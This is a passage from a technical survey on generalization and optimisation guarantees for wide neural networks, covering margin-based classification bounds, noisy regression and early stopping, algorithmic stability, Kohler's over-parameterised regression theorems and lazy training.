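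An earlier paper, *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019), bounds the expected error rate of SGD by four times the best mean loss of a linear model on the initial gradients, plus a term of order LB/√n. It requires the width to grow as n⁷. Chen and colleagues need only a polylogarithmic width and replace the second term by 8L²B²/n, but the factor on the first term rises from 4 to 24. In both papers L counts the output layer too. With L = 2, B = 1/γ = 10 and n = 10⁶, the second term falls from about 0.02 to 0.0032, and the factor n⁷ in Cao and Gu's width requirement is 10⁴².

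### Can the rate be better than 1/(γ²n)?

Li and colleagues cite lower bounds by Shamir (2021) and by Schliserman and Koren (2023) that match 1/(γ²n) up to a logarithmic factor. A small example shows why no method can do much better. It has k orthogonal inputs with random labels, of which k − 1 occur with probability 1/n each and the last has the remaining probability. The kernel matrix H∞ is ½ times the identity, so the margin is 1/√(2k) for every labelling. A sample of n examples misses each rare input with probability about 1/e, and any method then has to guess its label. The expected test error is therefore about k/(2en), which equals 1/(4eγ²n). For γ = 0.1 and n = 10⁶ this is 9 × 10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the upper bound without constants. The example does not show whether the factor L⁶ is necessary.

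On noisy XOR, γ is of order 1/d, so the rate predicts a test error of order d²/n. This agrees with a result of Wei and colleagues, cited by Ji and Telgarsky, that any classifier based on the tangent kernel needs about d² examples. Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 128 neurons for 500 steps with η = 0.1 and measured a test error of about 0.15d²/n, both when they varied n at d = 6 and when they varied d at n = 64. The experiment is small, since at d = 6 only 64 different inputs exist and a random sample of 64 contains about 63% of them. The width was also far below what the theorem requires, so the result supports the rate but not the width condition.

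### When does the margin exist, and how small is it?

In the infinite-width limit, γ is the margin of a support vector machine (a classifier that maximises its margin) with kernel H∞, so standard software can compute it for a dataset of moderate size. The margin on a random subset is an upper bound on the margin on the full set.

If two inputs with opposite labels are separated by a small angle θ, the margin γ is at most √(θ/(4π)), which is 0.089 for θ = 0.1. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires an angle of at least about 0.13 between opposite classes. Two close inputs with the same label make λ0 small but do not limit γ in this way. If a linear classifier separates the classes with margin γ₀, Ji and Telgarsky show that γ is at least γ₀/2, because half of the neurons are active on any input.

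If no two inputs are parallel, the margin is positive for any labels, because γ² ≥ λ0/n. For n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, this gives γ ≥ 0.01. But Ji and Telgarsky's theorem also limits how much any single neuron can contribute to U, and under that limit the general conversion guarantees only γ ≥ λ0/n, or 0.0001. The width 1/γ⁸ would then be 10³², compared with 10²² for n⁶/λ0⁴ in Du and colleagues' condition. So the margin argument improves on the eigenvalue argument only if the labels are related to the inputs.

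Random labels have no such relation, and the margin is at most of order 1/√n. The test bound 1/(γ²n) is then of order one, as expected for labels that cannot be predicted. Ji and Telgarsky state the margin bound as 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, but this constant cannot be right, because n orthogonal inputs have a margin of 1/√(2n) for every labelling.

Label noise is a more common problem. If the same input can occur with either label, no direction U separates the whole distribution, and Ji and Telgarsky's test theorem doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues require a margin for only a fraction 1 − ρ of the training examples. The remaining examples add to the loss of the comparison model, and the bound on the training loss never falls below three times that loss, however long training runs. If wrong labels give the comparison model a loss of 0.05, for example, the bound stops at 0.15.

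Requiring a margin on every training example has the same problem. If a tenth of the labels are random, those examples alone limit γ² to order 10/n, and the test bound never falls below order 0.1.

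## Regression with noisy labels and when to stop

A wide network can fit noisy regression labels exactly, but fitting the noise increases its test error. Suppose each label is f*(x) plus noise with mean zero. For the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the best predictor is f*, and the excess risk of f is half the mean squared distance between f and f*. A network with zero training loss differs from f* by the label noise at every training input.

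### What an exact fit can cost

*Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2019) proves that gradient descent can fit noisy labels almost perfectly and still generalize poorly. The network is a sum of many small subnetworks with logistic activations. With enough of them, each training input has a subnetwork whose random weights make it output almost 1 there and almost 0 at the other training inputs. Gradient descent then only has to adjust the output weights. It brings the mean squared training error to within 1/(n log n) of the lowest value that any function can reach, where n is the number of training examples. For one-dimensional inputs and subnetworks with two layers of two neurons, the theorem uses n³⁷ subnetworks and 2n⁹⁷ steps.

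The negative result applies to any method that fits this closely, whatever its width. The inputs take the values 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 with equal probability, and the labels are +1 or −1 by coin flip, so f* is zero everywhere and predicting zero would give no error. A close fit must output roughly the mean label at each training input. If an input appears N times in the sample, the expected square of that mean is 1/N. Since N is roughly a Poisson variable with mean 1, the inputs in the sample contribute about 0.48 to the expected squared error on their own.

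Kohler and Krzyżak state a lower bound of 1/6 on the worst-case error of their trained network when n is large. The last step of their proof drops a factor of ½, but the exact expectation supports the bound. Other methods have a worst-case error that tends to zero as n grows whenever f* is smooth, so the failure here comes from the network's close fit to the noisy labels.

The example depends on inputs that repeat. A new input coincides with a training input about 63% of the time, and the network then returns the memorised noise. Kohler and Krzyżak point out that their result doesn't contradict Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, who found an interpolating method with optimal rates when the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. With such a density, an interpolating function can have a narrow spike at each training input and be accurate almost everywhere else.

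The distribution in the example also changes with n, so the theorem limits worst-case guarantees and doesn't predict failure on a given dataset. It doesn't rule out wide networks as such, either. The later title cited in *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) adds the words "minimizing the empirical risk", and a 2025 theorem by Kohler bounds the test error of an over-parameterised network, with a step count that grows as the cube of the width.

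### When an exact fit predicts well

For labels without noise, an exact fit can come with a good guarantee. Arora and colleagues bound the test error of their two-layer ReLU network, trained to zero loss, by

√(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y/n)

for any loss that changes no faster than the prediction, such as the absolute error. The quantity yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the squared distance that the weights travel. With the kernel fixed and zero initial outputs, gradient flow moves the weights by Jᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y in total, and JJᵀ = H∞. The Rademacher argument used for classification then turns a distance B into a test error of √2·B/√n. The width does not appear in the bound, although the proof needs a very wide network and a small initialisation.

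The quantity yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y equals Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ, where vᵢ and λᵢ are the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so it is small if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. For linear labels y = b·x, half of the neurons are active on any input, so moving each wᵣ by 2aᵣb/√m changes the output of a very wide network by b·x. This movement has squared length 4‖b‖², and gradient flow moves the weights no further than this. With ‖b‖ = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is at most √(8/10,000), or 0.028. In ten dimensions the labels have a typical size of about 0.32, so the bound is informative. Arora and colleagues also cover targets that are two-layer networks with cosine or even-power activations.

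Random labels of ±1 give an expected value of Σᵢ 1/λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to n/2, so this sum is at least 2n and the bound is about 2 or more, while predicting zero has an absolute error of only 1. Similarly, noise of standard deviation σ keeps the bound above roughly 2σ for every n, and small eigenvalues push it much higher. About 0.8σ of that is unavoidable under Gaussian noise, because f* itself has that absolute error, but the bound on the excess error doesn't shrink with more data.

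### Why stopping early removes noise

If f* lies mostly in the directions with large eigenvalues, which gradient descent fits first, training can stop before it fits the noise in the other directions.

Suppose the fixed-kernel model has 1,000 training examples, and each step halves the residual in ten directions and multiplies it by 0.9995 in the other 990. f* lies in those ten directions and has a mean square of 1 on the training inputs. The noise has variance 0.25 in every direction.

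| Steps | Mean squared training error | Mean squared distance from f* at the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.247 |

After ten steps the network has fitted ten of the 1,000 directions and 1% of the noise. The training error is still 0.245, close to the noise variance. Further training drives this error towards zero but makes the predictions about a hundred times worse.

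### Algorithmic stability

The table measures accuracy only at the training inputs. One way to extend the analysis to new inputs is to measure how much the trained network depends on any single training example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition, under which an algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes its expected loss on any input and label by at most ε.

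The expected gap between training and test loss is then at most ε. If we replace example i with a fresh one and retrain, the new network was not trained on the old example, so its loss on that example is a test loss. The expected gap is therefore the average change in an example's loss when that example is replaced and the network is retrained.

For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues bound the change by following two runs of SGD on datasets that differ in one example. Let G be the largest possible gradient of a single example's loss. A step on a shared example cannot push the two runs apart if the step size is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature. A step on the differing example can separate them by 2ηG, but SGD picks that example with probability only 1/n. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2GηT/n, and the losses differ by at most

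2G²ηT/n.

The bound worsens with ηT because each additional step can add to the differing example's effect on the weights. The same bound holds for full gradient descent, where the differing example contributes 1/n of every gradient.

The optimisation error instead falls as training continues. For full gradient descent on a convex loss, it is at most D²/(2ηT), where D is the distance from the start to a minimiser. The two terms are equal at ηT = D√n/(2G), where their sum is 2GD/√n. With G = D = 1 and n = 10,000, training should stop at ηT = 50, where the combined bound is 0.02. A strongly convex loss doesn't need a stopping time. If weight decay gives a convex loss a curvature of at least μ, Hardt and colleagues' bound is 2G²/(μn) however long training runs.

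If the loss isn't convex, even a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηB, where B bounds the curvature. With a constant step size, this distance can grow exponentially in T. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the step size fall as c/t. SGD usually takes many steps before it first picks the differing example, and by then the steps are short. Their bound is of order T^(1−1/(Bc+1))/n, which is √T/n when Bc = 1. For n = 10,000 and a million steps, that is 0.1, ignoring constants.

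This step-size schedule makes training very slow. With c = 1, the million step sizes add up to only about 14, a total that a constant step size of 0.1 reaches in 144 steps.

### Stability of shallow networks

Near initialisation, a wide network's loss is much closer to convex than the general bound implies. Richards and Rabbat (2021) use this in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* to permit longer steps. The matrix of second derivatives of one example's loss is the sum of two parts. One is ∇f∇fᵀ times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output f, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The other is the slope of the loss with respect to f times the matrix of second derivatives of f. With a smooth activation and an output scale of m^(−a), this other part is of order m^(−a), so the most negative curvature shrinks as the network widens.

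If that negative curvature is −κ, a shared step now multiplies the distance between the runs by about 1 + ηκ. Over T steps, this expansion stays bounded by a constant as long as ηT is at most of order 1/κ, which allows training up to ηT of order m^a. The width therefore has to grow as (ηT)² under the 1/√m scaling, but only as ηT under mean-field scaling. Richards and Rabbat conclude that wider networks, and those with a larger exponent a, are more stable and can train for longer.

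Their theorem allows step sizes of order t^(−q)/log T, with q between 0 and 1. If κ is at most T^(−(1−q)), the gap between training and test loss is of order T^(1−q)/n. A further condition on the sample size limits T to order n^(1/(2.5−2q)). With q = ¾ and n = 10,000, this allows about 10,000 steps and a gap of order 0.001. Ignoring constants, the width must then be about 100 for a = ½ and 10 for a = 1. These widths are modest because the step sizes add up to only about 4.

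Richards and Rabbat assume that the loss has bounded gradients, which holds for the squared loss only while the predictions stay bounded. To bound the test error itself, they also need the expected loss to have a minimiser with small norm.

Lei, Jin and Ying study the squared loss. According to Zhou and colleagues, stability arguments give an excess risk of order 1/√n for both gradient descent and SGD on shallow networks with smooth activations. At ηT = √n, the curvature condition alone requires a width of order n, or 10,000 neurons for n = 10,000, and a complete proof can require a larger width.

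Arora and colleagues object that stability bounds of this type become vacuous after many epochs. This matters less for noisy labels, because training should stop early anyway.

### From the trained network to the target

Zhou and colleagues take another route, which covers deep ReLU networks and gives faster rates for smoother targets. They train with the mean squared loss and a step size of at most 1/5, on inputs of length 1 and labels of size at most 1. Paired neurons again make the initial outputs zero. The proof links the trained network to f* through three intermediate functions:

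- the linear approximation of the network at its initial weights, evaluated at the trained weights
- the function that gradient descent produces after T steps with the network's initial tangent kernel
- the function that it produces with the infinite-width kernel.

The excess risk is at most a constant times the sum of the four squared distances along this chain.

| From | To | Squared distance | Width for 0.01 |
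|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Linear approximation | L^(14/3)(ηT)^(4/3)/m^(1/3) | 10¹⁴ |
| Linear approximation | Finite-width kernel | L^(14/3)(ηT)^(7/3)/m^(1/3) | 10²⁰ |
| Finite-width kernel | Infinite-width kernel | L(ηT)⁴/m^(1/3) | 10³⁰ |
| Infinite-width kernel | f* | (ηT)^α/n + 1/(ηT)^(2β) | Any |

The table omits constants, logarithms and smaller terms. The last column gives the width at which each distance falls to 0.01 when ηT = 100, ignoring depth factors.

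This analysis does not require λ0 to be positive. To show that the weights stay near their initial values, Zhou and colleagues use the comparison argument from the classification proofs, with the initial weights as the comparison network. Each step then adds at most 4η to the squared distance from the initial weights, so after T steps the weights have moved at most 2√(ηT), which is 20 when ηT = 100. Unlike the bounds based on λ0, this one grows with the training time.

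The last row covers the statistical problem. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the integral operator that Su and Yang use, and let fᵢ be the components of f* along its eigenfunctions. The target f* has smoothness β if Σᵢ fᵢ²/λᵢ^(2β) is finite. At β = ½, the infinite-width linear model can produce f* with a finite movement of the weights. After T steps, gradient descent leaves a fraction of about e^(−2ηTλᵢ) of each fᵢ² unfitted. The product e^(−2ηTλ)λ^(2β) is largest at λ = β/(ηT), so the unfitted part of f* is at most of order 1/(ηT)^(2β).

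The capacity exponent α, which Zhou and colleagues write as γ, describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. They assume that Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) is at most a constant times λ^(−α) for every λ > 0. At λ = 1/(ηT), this sum roughly counts the directions that training has had time to fit. Each direction contributes noise of order 1/n, so the total noise is at most of order (ηT)^α/n. The assumption always holds with α = 1. For a two-layer ReLU network with uniform inputs on the sphere, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−d/(d−1)), so α is (d−1)/d, or 0.9 in ten dimensions.

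### Steps, risk and width

The noise term and the unfitted part are equal when ηT = n^(1/(2β+α)). With a constant step size, Zhou and colleagues therefore stop after

T = n^(1/(2β+α)) steps,

rounded up, and obtain an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+α)) times log⁴(n/δ). The theorem assumes 2β + α > 1. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the best rate for kernel methods under the same assumptions. The third row of the table must not exceed this risk, so the width has to be at least

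L¹⁴ n^((6β+12)/(2β+α)).

The 12 in the exponent comes from the third row alone. Solving (ηT)⁴/m^(1/3) ≤ n^(−2β/(2β+α)) for m requires cubing both sides, which turns (ηT)⁴ into (ηT)¹². A separate condition, of order L²²d³n^(7/(2β+α)) up to logarithms, keeps the linear approximation valid. At n = 10,000, α = 1 and various β, the formulas give the following values, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of L and d.

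| Smoothness β | Steps T | Excess risk | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 465 | 0.046 | 10³⁶ |
| ½ | 100 | 0.01 | 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 22 | 0.0022 | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 7 | 0.0006 | 10¹⁹ |

A smoother target needs fewer steps and a narrower network. At β = ½, the rate is the same 1/√n as in the stability results for shallow networks, but the required width is 10³⁰. With ten times as many steps at that width, the noise term rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the width term from 0.01 to 100. A longer run would need a far wider network to keep the guarantee, and the extra steps would also make the predictions noisier.

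The factor (ηT)⁴ comes from how the difference between the two kernels accumulates in the proof. Suppose the kernels differ by at most Δ on any pair of inputs. Each step adds an error of order ηΔ to the predictions on the training inputs, so the error after T steps is of order ηTΔ. These errors change the residuals used to update the predictions on new inputs, where they accumulate again over the T steps. The final difference in predictions is at most 6(ηT)²Δ, and squaring it gives the fourth power.

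Zhou and colleagues' estimate of Δ is also large, at √L/m^(1/6). For a two-layer network, each kernel entry is an average over independent neurons, so its error is of order 1/√m. With that value of Δ, the third row would need a width of only about 10¹⁰ at ηT = 100, and the second row, at 10²⁰, would set the required width. The width of 10³⁰ therefore comes from the estimates in the proof, and there is no reason to think that training needs it.

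A sample of 10,000 is also too small for the theorem to apply, so the numbers above only illustrate how it scales. For β = ½ and α = 1, the theorem requires n ≥ 6.9 × 10⁹/δ. With δ = 0.01, this is 6.9 × 10¹¹ examples, with about 830,000 steps and a width of nearly 10⁸⁹. The risk bound also includes the factor log⁴(n/δ), which is about 36,000 at n = 10,000. Even without other constants, the bound falls below 1 only at a little over 10¹² examples.

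The theorem settles the question that Kohler and Krzyżak's example leaves open. With α = 1, it allows any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, including one that produces repeated inputs. If we place their n inputs on an arc of the sphere and keep the coin-flip labels, f* is still zero and satisfies every smoothness condition. The stopped network's error then tends to zero as n grows, while the error of any function that fits the labels closely stays above a positive constant.

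In practice β and α are unknown, so practitioners cannot use the formula to choose T for a given dataset. Instead, they usually track the error on held-out examples and stop when it starts to rise. A wrong guess raises the risk by a limited amount. If β is really 1 but training stops at the time for β = ½, the risk at n = 10,000 is about 0.01 instead of 0.0022, again ignoring constants.

### The same rate with SGD

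Zhou and colleagues prove the same rate for SGD with one example per step, up to logarithms and in expectation over the random choice of examples. The risk bound gains a term of order η, because the gradient noise doesn't vanish when the labels are noisy. To push this term below the target risk, the step size has to fall as n^(−2β/(2β+α)), apart from a logarithm, and the number of steps rises to

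T = n^((2β+1)/(2β+α)).

The product ηT is the same as for gradient descent up to a logarithmic factor. The width also depends on the same power of n, but the depth factor rises from L¹⁴ to L²⁰.

At α = 1, SGD takes n steps for every β, equivalent to one pass over the data. For n = 10,000 and β = ½, SGD evaluates 10,000 gradients, while full gradient descent evaluates a million in its 100 steps. More passes help if the eigenvalues fall faster. At α = ½ and β = ½, T is n^(4/3), or about 22 passes. In these bounds, SGD needs fewer gradient evaluations than full gradient descent by a factor of n^(α/(2β+α)), whereas it needs far more in Zou and Gu's bounds for fitting every label.

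Earlier guarantees of this kind for SGD needed much wider networks. Zhou and colleagues list a result for one-pass SGD on shallow networks with smooth activations that achieves the same rate but requires a width exponential in n. Xu and Zhu's bound for deep ReLU networks requires a width exponential in the depth and gives no explicit rate. Zhou and colleagues require a width only polynomial in n and the depth, which they achieve by controlling the signals in the random network for all inputs on the sphere at once.

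## A regression bound whose step count grows as the cube of the width

Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, proves a guarantee similar to Zhou and colleagues' for noisy regression, but for a different network. The number of steps grows as the cube of the width, whereas the width does not appear in Zhou and colleagues' step counts. Kohler's theorem covers the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors of one specific network, so every power of the width can be traced to a step in the proof.

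### The network and the guarantee

The network is a weighted sum of K small networks that run side by side:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ gⱼ(x), with j running from 1 to K.

Each gⱼ has L layers of up to r neurons with the logistic activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so its output lies between 0 and 1. L and r depend only on the target's smoothness and the input dimension, so K determines the width. The outer weights vⱼ start at zero. The input weights are drawn uniformly from a range of order n^τ log n, with τ = 1/(2p + d), and the other inner weights start in a fixed range. Gradient descent trains all the weights on the mean squared error F = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

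The target f* has smoothness p ≥ ½. For p = 1 this means that f* changes no faster than a constant times the distance between inputs, and larger values of p put similar limits on its derivatives. The inputs are bounded, and the label noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. With

η = c/(nK³) and T of order K³/log n,

the expected squared distance between f* and the trained network, with its outputs clipped at order log n, is at most of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)+ε) for any ε > 0. Apart from ε, no method can guarantee a better rate for such targets, as Stone proved in 1982. The theorem needs neither a positive λ0 nor a margin.

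### Three terms in the optimisation lemma

Let w* be the weights of a comparison network near the start w(0). Kohler's lemma bounds the smallest loss during training by

F(w*) + ‖w* − w(0)‖²/(2ηT) + 12βCδ² + ½ηD².

Here β, of order log n, bounds the labels and the comparison network's outputs. C limits how fast the gradient of f changes with the weights, δ is the radius within which training stays, and D bounds the gradient of the loss.

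The proof applies the comparison argument for classification to the network's linear approximation at the current weights. The squared loss F_lin of that linear model is convex and has the same value and gradient as F at those weights. As before, the distance to w* gives the first of the three error terms, and the overshoot gives the last. The middle term comes from using F(w*) instead of F_lin(w*), since the linear approximation's outputs at w* can differ from the comparison network's by order Cδ².

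The middle term limits how long training can run. If every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F‖², the weights move a distance of at most √(2ηT F(w(0))), so δ² is proportional to ηT. Keeping the linearisation error to order 1/n, up to a logarithm, therefore limits ηT to order 1/(n log n).

### Where the cube comes from

The gradient of the loss is the average of 2(f − y)∇f over the examples. The proof bounds f by the sum of K outputs with bounded weights, so f − y can be as large as order K. Each small network contributes a fixed number of bounded entries to ∇f, so ∇f has length of order √K. Multiplying these two bounds gives D = cK^(3/2), so the overshoot term ½ηD² is of order ηK³. To reduce this term to order 1/n, Kohler takes η = c/(nK³). Since ηT is fixed at order 1/(n log n), the factors of n cancel and T is of order K³/log n.

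Kohler notes in the proof that a step size of order K^(−3/2) would keep training stable, and that only the overshoot term requires the cube. That term is a large overestimate. The loss starts at the mean squared label, which is at most of order log n, and no step increases the loss. The typical residual is therefore at most of order √(log n), far below K, and the gradient is at most of order √(K log n). With this value for D, a step size of order 1/(nK log n) is enough, and T falls to order K. This step size also keeps training stable, because the curvature of the loss is at most of order K.

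The remaining factor of K comes from the output scale, since the sum is not multiplied by 1/√K. As with the other near-initialisation bounds, the output scale alone does not make the number of steps grow. The growth also depends on the choice of w*.

### Many copies with small weights

Because ηT is so small, the first term of the lemma is about n log n times ‖w* − w(0)‖². For this term to be small, the comparison network's distance from w(0) must be much less than 1/√n. But the outer weights start at zero, and a useful network has outputs of order one.

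Kohler resolves this by replacing each small network with outer weight v by N identical copies, each with outer weight v/N. The output stays the same, but the squared distance of the outer weights from zero falls from v² to N(v/N)² = v²/N. The proof uses about n^(d/(2p+d)) different small networks, each with N = n^(3+d/(2p+d)) copies.

The proof states that the resulting squared distance is of order 1/n². With this N and the proof's bound on the outer weights, that holds only for d ≤ 2(p − q), where q is the largest integer below p, so never in more than two dimensions. In general, the exponent of n is 2(q + d)/(2p + d) − 3. The error does not affect the stated rate, because this exponent is still small enough.

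Copying also shows why a wider network need not take more steps. If K doubles, the initial network contains about twice as many usable copies, which halves the squared distance that the outer weights must cover. The inner weights add nothing to the distance because the comparison network can leave them at their random initial values. Half the training time ηT is then enough, and a step size proportional to 1/K is also halved, so T stays the same. The theorem's step count grows with K only because the proof keeps ηT fixed and overestimates the gradient.

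### One input and a target of smoothness 1

The copies have to exist in the random start. For each one, the proof looks for a small network whose inner weights all happen to lie within n^(−4) of the desired values. This search determines the required width: K must grow faster than

n^(4r(r+1)(L−1) + r(4d+6) + 6), with L = ⌈log₂(q + d)⌉ + 1 and r = 2⌈(2p + d)²⌉.

For p = d = 1, q is 0, so L = 1 and r = 2 × 9 = 18. The first part of the exponent is then zero, and the rest is 18 × 10 + 6 = 186. K must therefore exceed n¹⁸⁶, and the number of steps exceeds n⁵⁵⁸/log n. With 100 examples, this means more than 10³⁷² small networks and more than 10¹¹¹⁵ steps. For p = 1 and d = 2, L = 2 and r = 32, and the exponents rise to 4,678 for K and 14,034 for the steps.

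Much of the exponent 186 is unnecessary. When L = 1, each small network is a single neuron with two weights, one for the input and one for the bias, but the proof requires a match in 18 neurons with 36 weights. The chance of matching one weight is about n^(−13/3), so the chance of matching 36 is about n^(−156) and the chance of matching two is about n^(−26/3). The comparison network has n^(11/3) copies in all. With only the two weights that exist, the same argument gives K of about n^12.3 and K³ of about n³⁷.

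For 100 examples, the guaranteed error n^(−2/3) is 0.046, leaving out ε and the constant. Dividing the inputs into n^(1/3) intervals (about five here) and averaging the labels in each gives the same rate, so the theorem does not show that the network has any advantage over simple methods. It does show that gradient descent from a random start can reach a nearly optimal rate with a network size and step count polynomial in n, for fixed p and d. It does not show that training needs that many neurons or steps.

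### Why the extra width does not cause overfitting

The weights stay bounded during training, which limits the size of the network's derivatives. The input weights have range A, of order n^τ log n, so the k-th derivatives of f are at most of order KAᵏ. If we divide the input space into cubes of side about 1/(AK^(1/k)), we can approximate any network that training can reach by a polynomial of degree k − 1 on each cube. There are on the order of AᵈK^(d/k) cubes.

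Since K is a power of n, a large enough k keeps the factor K^(d/k) below any chosen power of n. The network then behaves as if it had about n^(d/(2p+d)) parameters, however many weights it has. Each of these parameters adds an error of order 1/n, so the total error is of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)), the rate in the theorem. The small ε accounts for the factor K^(d/k) and the logarithms. With K = n¹⁸⁶ and d = 1, keeping this factor to at most n^0.01 requires k to be at least 18,600, and the constant in the theorem depends on k.

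In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the stopping time limits how much noise the network can fit. Here the limit comes mainly from the range of the input weights. Kohler and Krzyżak's 2019 warning about fitting noise used a network that could isolate single training inputs 1/n apart, which requires input weights of order n or more. For p = d = 1, the range here is only of order n^(1/3) log n. Setting the range, L and r requires knowing p.

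### Fewer steps in related theorems

*Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2022) proves an earlier theorem for a loss with a penalty on the outer weights. The number of steps grows as K^(3/2), and the theorem needs a much smaller K because each inner weight may differ from its desired value by as much as log n. But its rate is only about n^(−1/(1+d)), which is nearly optimal for p = ½ but not for smoother targets. With L = 2, the logarithmic factors also amount to (log n)³¹, or about 4 × 10²⁰ for n = 100.

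Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, recover the power K^(3/2) without a penalty. Each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F‖², so the overshoots add up to at most the initial loss F(w(0)), and their average is at most F(w(0))/T. This bound replaces ½ηD², so the step size only has to be small enough for stability. They also show that the weights never get farther from w* than they were at the start, at least until the loss is about as low as the comparison network's. The linearisation error then depends on ‖w* − w(0)‖² instead of δ², and ηT can rise to order 1/(log n)².

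The table compares the theorems for p = d = 1. It omits constants, and it omits logarithms except in ηT. For the 2022 result, it uses L = 2 and r = 2, the smallest permitted r.

| Result | Steps | ηT | K | Steps for this K | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and Krzyżak, penalised loss | K^(3/2) | log n | n¹⁰ | n¹⁵ | n^(−1/2) |
| Kohler | K³ | 1/(n log n) | n¹⁸⁶ | n⁵⁵⁸ | n^(−2/3) |
| Kohler and colleagues, dependent data | K^(3/2) | 1/(log n)² | n¹⁰⁶ | n¹⁵⁹ | n^(−2/3) |

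The 2026 theorem also allows examples that depend on one another, as in a time series, provided the dependence decays exponentially. The proof splits the data into about (log n)² groups of widely spaced examples and treats the examples within each group as nearly independent. For n = 10,000, this gives 85 groups of about 118 examples each. The resulting loss is absorbed into the factor n^ε in the asymptotic rate, but it is substantial at this sample size.

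A different remedy is to choose the step size from the data. *Statistically guided deep learning*, which Kohler wrote with Krzyżak, acknowledges that the K and T of the 2025 theorem are too large for anyone to compute the estimate. Its algorithm sets η = 1/T and doubles T until three conditions hold:

- the average of η‖∇F‖² over the run is at most of order 1/n
- the final loss is not much above the average loss
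- the weights have moved a squared distance of at most order log(n)/n.

The first condition measures the overshoot, for which the 2025 proof uses a worst-case bound. The theorem still bounds T by K³ times a power of log n, but the algorithm finished in a reasonable time in simulations with one input variable.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, apply a similar idea to a fully connected network from which they randomly remove most connections before training. They start each step size η at 1/n and halve it until the loss falls by at least (η/2)‖∇F‖², or until η reaches a floor of order m^(−3/2), up to logarithms, where m is the number of neurons per layer. Training ends when the step sizes add up to at least 1, so it takes at least n steps and at most about m^(3/2), up to logarithms. The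 error rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, without the extra n^ε.

The group has also studied classification. Kohler and Krzyżak (2023), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier*, train all the weights of a transformer encoder by gradient descent and bound how fast its misclassification probability approaches the lowest possible value.

### Training only the output layer

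Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if gradient descent trains only the outer weights and leaves the inner weights at their random values. Kohler and colleagues later write that learning the inner weights "is not important" in these results. For p = d = 1 and n = 10,000, the input weights start in a range of about ±200, ignoring constants, while all the weights together move a distance of order 0.01, so the trained network uses essentially the same features it had at the start.

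The theorem therefore cannot explain any benefit from learned features. It also does not show that such features are useless, because no method can improve on the worst-case rate when the target is known only to be smooth. The 2026 theorem for dependent data improves the rate when the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension d*, by replacing d with d* in the exponent. That gain comes from needing fewer cubes to cover the inputs, so it does not require learned features.

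Learned features could matter more for targets built from simpler parts. Suppose f* takes ten inputs but is a composition of functions of two variables, each of smoothness 1. Networks that minimise the training loss exactly over a suitable class then reach an error of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. The rate for a general target with ten inputs is n^(−1/6). With a million examples, these rates are 0.001 and 0.1. Kohler lists as an open problem whether the gradient descent theorem extends to such compositions.

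## Training in which the weights move far

In nearly all the theorems so far, the weights stay so close to their random start that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. They argue that it results from a choice of scale and that almost any model can be made to train this way.

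### Lazy training as an objection

The effect appears in a model with a single weight w and output f(w) = α(w² − 1). Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the label is 1, so gradient descent has to reach w = √(1 + 1/α). With α = 1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.41 and the derivative of f grows by 41%. With α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the derivative grows by 0.5%, so a straight line approximates f well throughout training.

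For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues measure this with

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²,

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at the start. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1. In the example κ is 1/(2α), or 0.5 and 0.005. For a two-layer network with smooth neurons and output scale m^(−a), κ is at most of order m^(−1/2) + m^(a−1). The usual scale a = ½ gives 1/√m, which is 0.01 at a width of 10,000. Under mean-field scaling, a = 1, the bound stays of order one at every width.

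The objection is that successful networks don't seem to train lazily. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR10 normally and again with α = 10⁷, a setting that makes them effectively linear in their weights.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
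| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

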